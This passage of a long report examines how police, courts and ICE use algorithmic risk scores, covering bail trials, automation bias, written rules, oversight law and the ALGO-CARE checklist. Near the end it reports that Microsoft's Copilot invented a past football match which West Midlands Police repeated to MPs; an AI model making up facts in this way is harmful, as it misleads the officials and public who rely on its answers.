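Suppose that 140 signature bonds go badly and 560 go well in a group of 1,000 without the printout, and that 145 go badly and 575 go well in an equal group with it. With the printout, 5 more bonds go badly and 15 more go well, so it prevented a net ten wrong decisions (5 − 15 = −10).

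In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in wrong decisions, whether they counted missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. They call these results an illustration of their method because they had only about 40% of the trial's cases.

They also estimated that the framework, deciding alone, would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the commissioners did. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm, but they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Dane County's framework, by contrast, recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while commissioners imposed it on about 25%. Some of the framework's needless recommendations may therefore come from the rules that local officials chose, and not from the points.

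The trial cannot settle this because it compared the whole printout with no printout, so no commissioner saw the scores without the framework. Even without the printout, commissioners sometimes had some of the same facts about a person's record, so the trial partly measured the effect of adding those facts up.

The Dane County trial's results may also depend on which judge heard the cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2021 paper describes the cases as those of a single judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the trial's data to simulate additional judges and examine how a trial's estimated effect can change with biases in the judges' responses and with the way the trial assigns cases to them.

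### A second trial, without hearings

Judges in four Utah counties worked in conditions more like those of a custody officer at night, deciding from files on a screen with no hearing and no lawyers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests there, about half of them decided with the PSA.

The Utah judges were much stricter than the framework. When it recommended release without bail, judges who could not see the recommendation released the person in about 20% of cases, compared with about 28% for judges who could. Judges still demanded cash in nearly three-quarters of these cases. So even without lawyers to challenge the score, the judges showed little sign of general deference to it.

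The judges may have ignored useful information. Among people they released without seeing the PSA, 9.8% of those the framework would have released were arrested again, compared with 17.4% of those it would not have released. The framework therefore distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk people even among those the judges had chosen to release.

Imai and colleagues found that whether the PSA made decisions better or worse overall depended on how much harm they assigned to cash bail, a new crime and needless detention. They also argue that risk is an incomplete guide to these decisions, because two people who are equally likely to offend if released may respond differently to cash bail.

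Utah's software also could not produce a PSA for anyone with out-of-state records it could not read, which in effect was a rule barring the score for those people. Durham's HART had no such limit.

### A score inside an officer's judgement

The Active Risk Management System (ARMS) gives officers a written structure to follow instead of applying one to the score. Specialist officers in all 43 police forces in England and Wales use it to manage registered sex offenders in the community, so it guides supervision rather than detention. Kent and colleagues describe how it works.

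The officer assesses 11 factors. Six are signs of higher risk, such as hostility, poor self-management and opportunities to offend. Five are protective, such as a job, a relationship or a commitment to stop offending. The officer must then combine this assessment with a statistical score from a separate tool, Risk Matrix 2000, which uses facts that do not change. The result is a high, medium or low priority, which affects how often police visit the person at home and what goes into their management plan.

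No formula sets how much the score counts. An officer cannot rely on the score alone, because the form also has questions about the person's present life. But an officer can give it almost no weight, and two officers who both follow the guidance can assign the same man different priorities. Kent and colleagues think uncritical deference to the score is less of a danger here than inconsistent use or too little attention to it.

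Other research suggests that this second danger is real. Kent and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Guay and Parent in which professionals' overrides made a risk tool's predictions less accurate overall. Overrides that lowered the risk level performed worse than those that raised it. One possible reason is that officers count the same fact twice, for example by raising a man's priority because of old convictions that the score already includes. ARMS should reduce this problem by asking officers mainly about things that can change, provided the officers know what the score contains.

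A 2020 national evaluation by Mann and Lundrigan found that forces had not fully realised the framework's intended benefits. Assessments took a lot of staff time, police and probation worked too separately, and training differed between forces. Officers had trouble rating some factors, and the framework fitted some groups badly, including people with learning disabilities or mental health conditions. Internal monitoring had not revealed these problems.

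It is also hard to find the cause of a wrong priority. Kent and colleagues point out that the fault could lie in ARMS or in how an officer applied it. To help find the cause, a force could store the Risk Matrix level, the 11 ratings and the final priority separately, then check which best predicted later offences. More frequent visits to high-priority offenders would still complicate the comparison, because the visits may prevent offences.

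### When an agency rewrites the rules

The Risk Classification Assessment relied much more on written criteria. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used it since 2013 to help decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases continue. Officials chose the criteria, such as criminal record and family ties, and how much each one counted. The computer recommended detention or release, and officers could override the recommendation. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, concluded that the tool was time-consuming and ineffective in determining whom to release.

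In June 2018 Reuters reported that ICE had removed "release" from its risk assessment tool's possible recommendations in 2017 to fit the Trump administration's detention policy. An ICE spokesman confirmed the change and said staff could still override the tool. An officer who wanted to release a low-risk person now had to override the tool's recommendation.

According to figures that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained for a lawsuit, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it rated low risk from 2013 to June 2017, and about 3% over the next two years or so. The law may have required ICE to detain some low-risk people whatever the tool recommended, so these figures don't measure how often ICE overrode the tool. The change to the tool was also part of a broader policy, so it may not have caused the fall by itself.

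The case is still a serious problem for the claim that readable rules protect against misuse. Zeleznikow argued that people can see bias in rule-based systems because they can inspect the rules. The people who changed this rule understood it, and the change did what they wanted. Readable rules would have helped outsiders only if they could see the current version, but the public learned of the change months later from a news agency. Clear rules may also make such a change easier, because an official can delete one outcome without retraining a model.

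A rule can also drift from its purpose while its wording stays the same. Kent and colleagues give the example of DASH, a questionnaire that British police use in domestic abuse cases. It was designed to structure a conversation with the victim about known dangers. Although anyone could read the questions, police used the answers as a forecast, and the grading determines who gets specialist help. In one study, officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance.

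### Outdated rules and version records

Written rules become outdated just as learned scores do. VioGén's missing question on strangulation is one example. Dane County's framework has changed since its trial, so the trial measured the effect of an earlier version. The county expanded its use of the PSA before the trial's results were available. In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have a PSA from January 2020, four years before the final report.

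A version record helps reviewers tell which version of the system a result applies to. Each case file would store the versions of the points table, matrix and charge list used to make the recommendation. A separate log would record who approved each change, when and why. If a county changed the meaning of "pending charge" in June, researchers could compare flags before and after the change. Without the record, they might attribute a rise in flags to more dangerous defendants rather than to the new definition.

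Publishing that log would have revealed ICE's change only if ICE had kept the log honestly. A count of how often the tool recommends release is harder to evade. If a tool recommends release for a steady share of people and then for nobody, an inspector can see that something has changed without reading the rules.

### Rules that cover too much

The same counts can show when a rule applies too widely. For each rule, an agency needs to know how often it applies, how often it changes the recommendation and how often staff reject the result. PPIC, a California research institute, advises counties to track how predictions are used in decisions and to have judges state their reasons for overrides.

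In an invented example, a rule recommends cash bail for anyone charged with one of a list of offences.

| Measure over one year | People |
|---|---|
| All defendants | 1,000 |
| Rule applies | 120 |
| Matrix would have recommended cash bail anyway | 70 |
| Rule changes the recommendation | 50 |
| Judges give a signature bond despite the rule | 30 |
| Arrested again, among those 30 | 3 |

The rule applies to 12% of defendants but changes the recommendation for only 5%, and judges reject most of those changes. If 10% of other defendants on signature bonds are also rearrested, the rule does not seem to identify unusually risky people, and the agency might want to shorten the list.

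Outcomes alone would be a poor reason to do so after one year. With 3 arrests among 30 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%. The judges may also have picked the 30 safest people of the 50, in which case the rule was right about the other 20.

Ben-Michael and colleagues had a similar problem in 2021, when they tried to improve Dane County's rules using the trial data. A fixed rule gives everyone with the same facts the same recommendation, so the records don't show what a different recommendation would have done. They therefore looked for changes that would be safe even under pessimistic assumptions. They could justify flagging fewer people for violence only if they treated the harm from a violent arrest as fairly low. For the choice between a signature bond and cash bail, the data were too noisy to support any change.

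Reviewing every rule against outcomes is therefore slow, especially for rules about rare harms. Jurisdictions with the same rule could pool their records. An agency could also try a revised recommendation on randomly chosen cases, while a judge or officer still makes every decision.

### Facts that someone else controls

A sound rule still gives a bad result if the facts that trigger it are wrong, and people with an interest in the outcome sometimes control those facts. In the worked example, the man's flag depends on the police booking the incident as a violent offence. If they had booked it as disorderly conduct, his flag total would be 2 and the recommendation would be a signature bond.

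In San Francisco's pilot of the PSA, booking charges that did not lead to a conviction raised the recommended level of supervision in around 27% of cases. Officers did not necessarily exaggerate these charges, since police book people on early evidence and prosecutors may drop a true charge because a witness withdraws. But an officer who wanted someone held would know which charge to choose. Suspects can also learn from published criteria what to hide, and Kent and colleagues recognise this as a legitimate reason for police to keep some details secret.

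Recalculating the recommendation when prosecutors file charges, and keeping both results, is a better control than secrecy, which does nothing about facts that the police enter themselves. If one station's booking charges often raise recommendations and prosecutors often reduce those charges, a supervisor can ask why.

APPR's published PSA requirements prohibit scoring by hand, require every report to show the nine factors, and call for continuing checks on accuracy. Automatic scoring prevents arithmetic mistakes, but someone still has to check the factors against the original records in enough cases to find errors. In May 2026, San Francisco's budget analyst reported on a review in which the sheriff's office had checked 22 PSAs. A response in *Superior Court of California Pretrial Data* (2026) objected that the sample was small for a system that handled 7,946 cases in 2025.

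The objection is reasonable. If 5% of PSAs contained an error, a random sample of 22 would include no errors about one time in three. A sample of 90 would reduce that chance to about one in a hundred. Finding errors in one rule would take a much larger sample, because most of the sampled cases would not involve that rule.

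## Other safeguards: procedure, training and law

A force can also keep the score as it is and change how officers use it, for example by changing when the score appears or what officers must write down. Unlike written rules, these measures don't require anyone to predict which fact will make a score wrong, but they give the officer no new information about the suspect. A Durham officer who followed a perfect procedure would still have needed to learn from someone, or from a rule, that HART had no records from other forces.

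### Deciding before seeing the score

An officer who records a forecast before seeing the score has to read the file first, and the score cannot anchor that forecast. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this on 1,156 online workers in the United States. The workers estimated the chance that real defendants, if released before trial, would miss court or be arrested again. Each worker judged 40 defendants, and most had help from a risk score about as accurate as those that American courts use. Green and Chen graded every estimate by

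accuracy = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested, and 0 otherwise. Someone who answers 80% for a defendant who misses court gets 0.96, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.75.

| What the worker saw | Average accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 | 0% |
| Risk score, then the outcome after each estimate | 0.751 | 1% |
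| Risk score | 0.774 | 46% |
| Risk score after recording a first estimate | 0.782 | 60% |
| Risk score alone, with no worker | 0.803 | 100% |

The last column shows how far each group moved from unaided accuracy towards the accuracy of the score. The group that decided first did best, as it did in a parallel experiment on loans, but the gain over just showing the score was small. About 32% of the defendants missed court or were rearrested, so a worker who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.781, almost the same as the best group. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from learning how common these outcomes were rather than from judging which defendants were riskier.

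The experiment also provides no evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The groups that copied the score more often were more accurate, and no group of workers relied on the score more for the defendants on whom it was more accurate. As in other experiments of this kind, they had little chance to do so, because they saw only the facts the score used, plus race and gender.

An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrest gives some more direct support. Guo and colleagues reanalysed it and found that people's reliance on the recommendation was closer to the ideal when they made a prediction before seeing it, contrary to what the original researchers concluded.

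Estimating risk before seeing the score may also reduce bias. Workers in Green and Chen's study tended to give estimates above the score for Black defendants and below it for white defendants. The gap averaged 2.3 percentage points when workers saw the score straight away and 0.6 points when they made their own estimate first.

The main drawback of having officers write a first forecast is the time it takes. At two minutes each, forecasts for the 14,882 custody events that Durham recorded in 2013 would have taken about 500 hours. Officers might also defend a first forecast they should have abandoned, or write "moderate" to protect themselves. But supervisors would get the record they need to measure reliance on the scores.

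*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a system that goes further, showing the score only when it is predicted to be more accurate than the person's own estimate. In a custody suite, however, the software would not have the information an officer had just heard from a suspect, so its estimate of the officer's accuracy would be wrong in the cases where human knowledge matters most.

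### Reasons for accepting as well as departing

Some courts treat the score as the default and ask judges to justify only departures. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) explains why such an arrangement could produce over-reliance even in someone who knows exactly how good the tool is. In words, its condition for accepting advice is

accept if P(tool right) ≥ P(officer right) − effort ÷ (gain from being right + loss from being wrong)

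Suppose an officer gains 10 from being right and loses 10 from being wrong, and that working out and defending a decision that differs from the score takes effort worth 2. The last term is then 0.1. The officer will accept a tool that is right 65% of the time, even though their own judgement would be right 74% of the time. If accepting the score also took effort worth 1.5, the difference in effort would be only 0.5 and the last term 0.025. The officer would then do better relying on their own judgement.

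This is an argument from incentives, and real officers don't know these probabilities. The workers in Green and Chen's study could not reliably judge even their own accuracy. One format in the study came close to testing a default, because the form opened with the score's estimate filled in and workers had to change it to disagree. They were about as accurate as workers who saw the score beside an empty form. But changing an answer took one click and no explanation, so this is weak evidence about written reasons.

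*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) studied American judges who were used to the PSA. Even judges who claimed to focus on the details of the case said they checked the PSA scores before deciding and often deferred to them. The paper warns that instructing judges to follow the recommendation could cause automation bias even if they do not regard the instruction as binding. Requiring judges to give reasons only when they depart from the recommendation could easily have the same effect.

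If giving reasons took five minutes per case, officers in a force the size of Durham's would spend about 1,240 hours a year on it. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases would take about 124 hours and still show supervisors why officers accept or reject scores. However, officers may respond with stock phrases, and having to give reasons may lead some to reject correct scores they would otherwise have accepted.

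### Ranges instead of labels

HART gave the same "high" label to a man with 414 votes for that level and a man with 248. A number or a range would have shown the difference, but a range for the whole group's rate could mislead. About 2,750 events in 2013 got a "high" forecast, and a serious offence followed 34% of them. Allowing for chance variation in a group that size, the true rate is between about 32% and 36%. An officer who saw "32% to 36%" might think the tool had estimated one man's risk to within a few points, when the range describes only the group.

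A range from several equally accurate models, like the 78 that Singh and Castillo built, would be more useful. It would be wide for people whose rating depends on arbitrary choices in building the model.

The evidence on numbers is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that people in the rearrest experiment did better when they gave a probability than when they made a yes-or-no prediction. That finding is about how people give their own predictions, not how a tool displays its forecast. Green and Chen's workers saw a percentage instead of a label and still could not tell when to trust it. A range takes almost no time to read, but a biased officer who sees "20% to 60%" can choose whichever end fits what they already believe.

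### Training with errors, and feedback

In training, officers could work through cases where the tool is wrong for a reason they can discover, such as an arrest recorded under a different spelling of the person's name. This would teach them where to look for errors, which a general warning about automation bias does not.

Training officers to spot a tool's errors may make them distrust the tool in general. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of a child-abuse hotline, cites research showing that people rely on an algorithm less after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, though giving them some control over it can counter this. Suppose a tool is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases. Before a course, officers reject 10% of its wrong outputs and 2% of its correct ones. Afterwards, they reject 30% and 10%. They now catch 40 more errors but reject 64 more correct outputs, so they make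 24 more mistakes overall.

People may also neglect good advice more often than they follow bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer, while AI misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had started out right. Custody officers may behave differently, but training courses should include cases where the tool is right and the suspect's appearance is misleading, and should mark officers on both rejecting good advice and following bad advice.

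In Green and Chen's experiment, giving workers feedback on what happened after each case removed nearly all the benefit of the score. After the first outcome, the share of estimates that matched the score fell from 43% to an average of 26%, and workers moved towards answers of 0% and 100%. They seem to have started guessing what each defendant would do instead of estimating a risk.

Feedback on groups of cases might avoid this. For instance, an officer could learn that 9 of the last 50 people they rated "low" were arrested again. With a two-year forecast like HART's, the officer would have to wait two years for this feedback, and it would cover only people who had been free to offend.

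### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the duty of human oversight, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard, override or reverse their output. VioGén lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it, which would be hard to reconcile with the last requirement if the Act's definition of AI covers the system.

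Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the duty to make people aware of automation bias falls on the supplier, while the agency using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and accountability. The agency must assign oversight to competent people, but suppliers may treat a warning as enough to meet their own duty. Breaches would also be hard to prove, because often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. They add that suppliers could encourage staff to reject good advice too often. They propose technical standards that refer to current research and hold both suppliers and agencies accountable.

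These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has them start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The same amendment weakened a separate duty on staff knowledge, so that organisations must now support the development of "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

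Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that under the Commission's guidelines, people should review the output meaningfully. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that those guidelines are not binding.

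Lawyers could argue either way about how the ban would treat a tool like HART. Most of HART's predictors described the person's past, but a few described the current arrest. The exemption concerns a person's involvement in a crime, rather than whether they will commit another. Written rules that brought in verified recent facts would make it harder to say that an assessment rested solely on profiling, but that defence would be weaker if the officer accepted every result. Courts may take a while to settle such questions. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum article written about a year after the ban began, noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

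### Warnings in Wisconsin and meaningful involvement in Britain

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), also known as *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS at sentencing but required written warnings. Apart from the notice about the tool's original purpose, reports must disclose that:

- the supplier treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret;
- the scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual;
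- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.

The court also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must explain which other factors support the sentence.

Green and Chen criticise the ruling for assuming that judges can tell good predictions from bad ones, which the workers in their study could not do. The warnings are also the same in every case, so they give a judge no more reason to doubt one defendant's score than another's. A written rule that appears only when a relevant record is missing gives the judge something to check. The duty to explain other factors may help more than the warnings, but a judge can find those factors after the score has influenced the decision.

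In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on decisions that a computer makes alone. For police, the rules cover decisions that have a seriously adverse effect on someone and are made without "meaningful human involvement". The police must tell the person about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The Act generally forbids these decisions if they use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, unless the person consents or another law authorises the decision.

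These rules do not normally apply, because a custody officer makes the final decision. Over-reliance might make them apply if the officer approved every score within seconds, because the law requires considering how far a decision depends on profiling. But the Act sets no minimum time or override rate for the officer's involvement to count as meaningful, and an override rate would be a poor test, as the earlier arithmetic on acceptance rates shows.

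Other legal duties apply to the tool's design. In *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, Yeung and Harkens (2023) examine administrative law, human rights, data protection and the duty on public bodies to consider equality. They argue that developers routinely ignore these duties when they choose data and labels. For example, Urwin's thesis describes HART as forecasting "offender dangerousness", although the people it rated had not been convicted of the offence they were held for. Yeung and Harkens want developers to work with lawyers from the start, and authorities to abandon any tool that cannot be shown to comply with the law.

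### The ALGO-CARE checklist

Oswald and colleagues drew on Durham's experience to write ALGO-CARE, guidance for police forces considering an algorithmic tool. Each letter stands for a group of questions. The last column adds a difficulty HART would have had with each group.

| Heading | What the force should ask | A difficulty with HART |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Does an officer keep the decision? | Durham's trial did not test whether officers deferred |
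| Lawful | Is the use necessary and proportionate for a police purpose? | The forecast had no bearing on most grounds for detention |
| Granularity | Are the output and data detailed and sound enough? | "High" covered both murder and robbery |
| Ownership | Who controls, maintains and updates the tool? | Keeping the model up to date took too many resources |
| Challengeable | How do people learn of the tool's use, and who audits it? | A suspect could hardly contest a count of intelligence reports |
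| Accuracy | Can the force check accuracy regularly and justify the errors? | Accuracy was 62.8% on old records and 53.8% in the trial |
| Responsible | Is the use fair, transparent and in the public interest? | One predictor described the area's social make-up |
| Explainable | Can the force explain the rules and the weight of each factor? | The forest had over 4.2 million decision points |

The checklist covers much more than deference. Using it would have exposed several of HART's problems, and it includes a question about what other human decisions would make the result more objective. It is weak on over-reliance because a force can truthfully answer "yes" to the first question without knowing whether officers ever use their discretion. Oswald and colleagues expected Durham's officers to use their discretion, because they would often have information that the model lacked.

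The checklist also comes partly from people with a stake in the tool, and Yeung and Harkens question why the paper that introduced it declared no conflict of interest.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who also ran the experiment on deciding first, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argues that people mostly cannot do the supervising these policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies make doubtful tools look safe, so agencies adopt them without having to defend them and can blame the person overseeing the tool when something goes wrong.

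ICE's risk tool illustrates the second flaw. When the public learned that the tool could no longer recommend release, a spokesman said that staff could still override it.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the justification and evidence. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly worries that many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

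Some people supervise these tools well. The hotline staff overrode miscalculated scores more often than correct ones, and about a tenth of the bail judges outperformed their algorithm. These results suggest that oversight can work, but they give a police force little reason to assume that its own officers have the same skill.

Another reply is that a stronger duty could fix the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require measures that make automation bias less likely, not just a notice. They also suggest that human oversight may be worth keeping even if it causes some errors, because lawmakers may value keeping decisions in human hands. A suspect could reasonably care about that too, but it is a different benefit from catching a wrong score, and it depends on the officer really making the decision.

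A third reply is that if agencies had to prove that oversight worked before using a score, officers would meanwhile decide without it. HART was clearly better than Durham's officers at identifying people who would not reoffend, so Green's test could delay tools that keep people out of cells. Small trials could shorten the delay, and they would provide the evidence he asks for. His argument does not require removing the officer's power to override the score. It is strongest against agencies that cite this power as a safeguard without checking whether officers use it well.

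### What police in England and Wales are adopting

So far, police in England and Wales have adopted mainly principles and guidance. In 2023 all their chiefs signed a covenant promising transparent, accountable and responsible use of AI, and forces now have a national AI Playbook and a Responsible AI Checklist. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Playbook includes an instruction to check for racial disparities, but that such guidance gives little detail on how to do so. Forces rarely carry out or publish these checks. Unlike central government departments, police forces do not have to publish records of their algorithmic tools, and only two police records had appeared by 2025.

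In *Police use of AI*, Cardoso (2026) of the civil liberties group Liberty describes what can happen under voluntary rules. Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council built models that gave risk scores to adults and children. They shut down two of the models after years of use because the scores were inaccurate. The force said it had an ethics group to review its AI systems, but a 2023 records request showed that the group had not met.

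Over-reliance now affects other AI tools as well as risk scores. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Iannacci and Karanasios, 2026) describes how West Midlands Police used false information from Microsoft's Copilot assistant when it decided to keep Israeli football fans away from a match. Copilot had invented an earlier game, and senior officers repeated the claim to MPs. Iannacci and Karanasios recommend regular training in questioning AI outputs. Such training would help more in a case like this, where a quick check would have exposed the error, than with a forecast that nobody can check at the time.

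The government's newest response is Police.AI, a national body created in 2026 to bring expertise to scrutinising police AI. Cardoso welcomes it but argues that it needs the power to regulate, and that forces should have to show that a tool is effective, safe and compatible with people's rights before they get funding for it. A body with that power could require the kind of test on custody officers that individual forces have not run. It would also have to deal with private companies. Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* that the system relies heavily on them. A force that buys a finished product may be unable to hide the score until the officer has recorded a forecast, unless the contract provides for it.

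Some people would reject the scores even with written rules and better procedures. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to discuss 13 uses of AI. All four groups that returned a form on predicting reoffending rated it an unacceptable risk, because they objected to predicting a person's future crimes at all. They were less opposed to predicting who might become a victim, which three of five groups would allow with strict checks. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial inequality, so the participants do not represent the police or the public as a whole.
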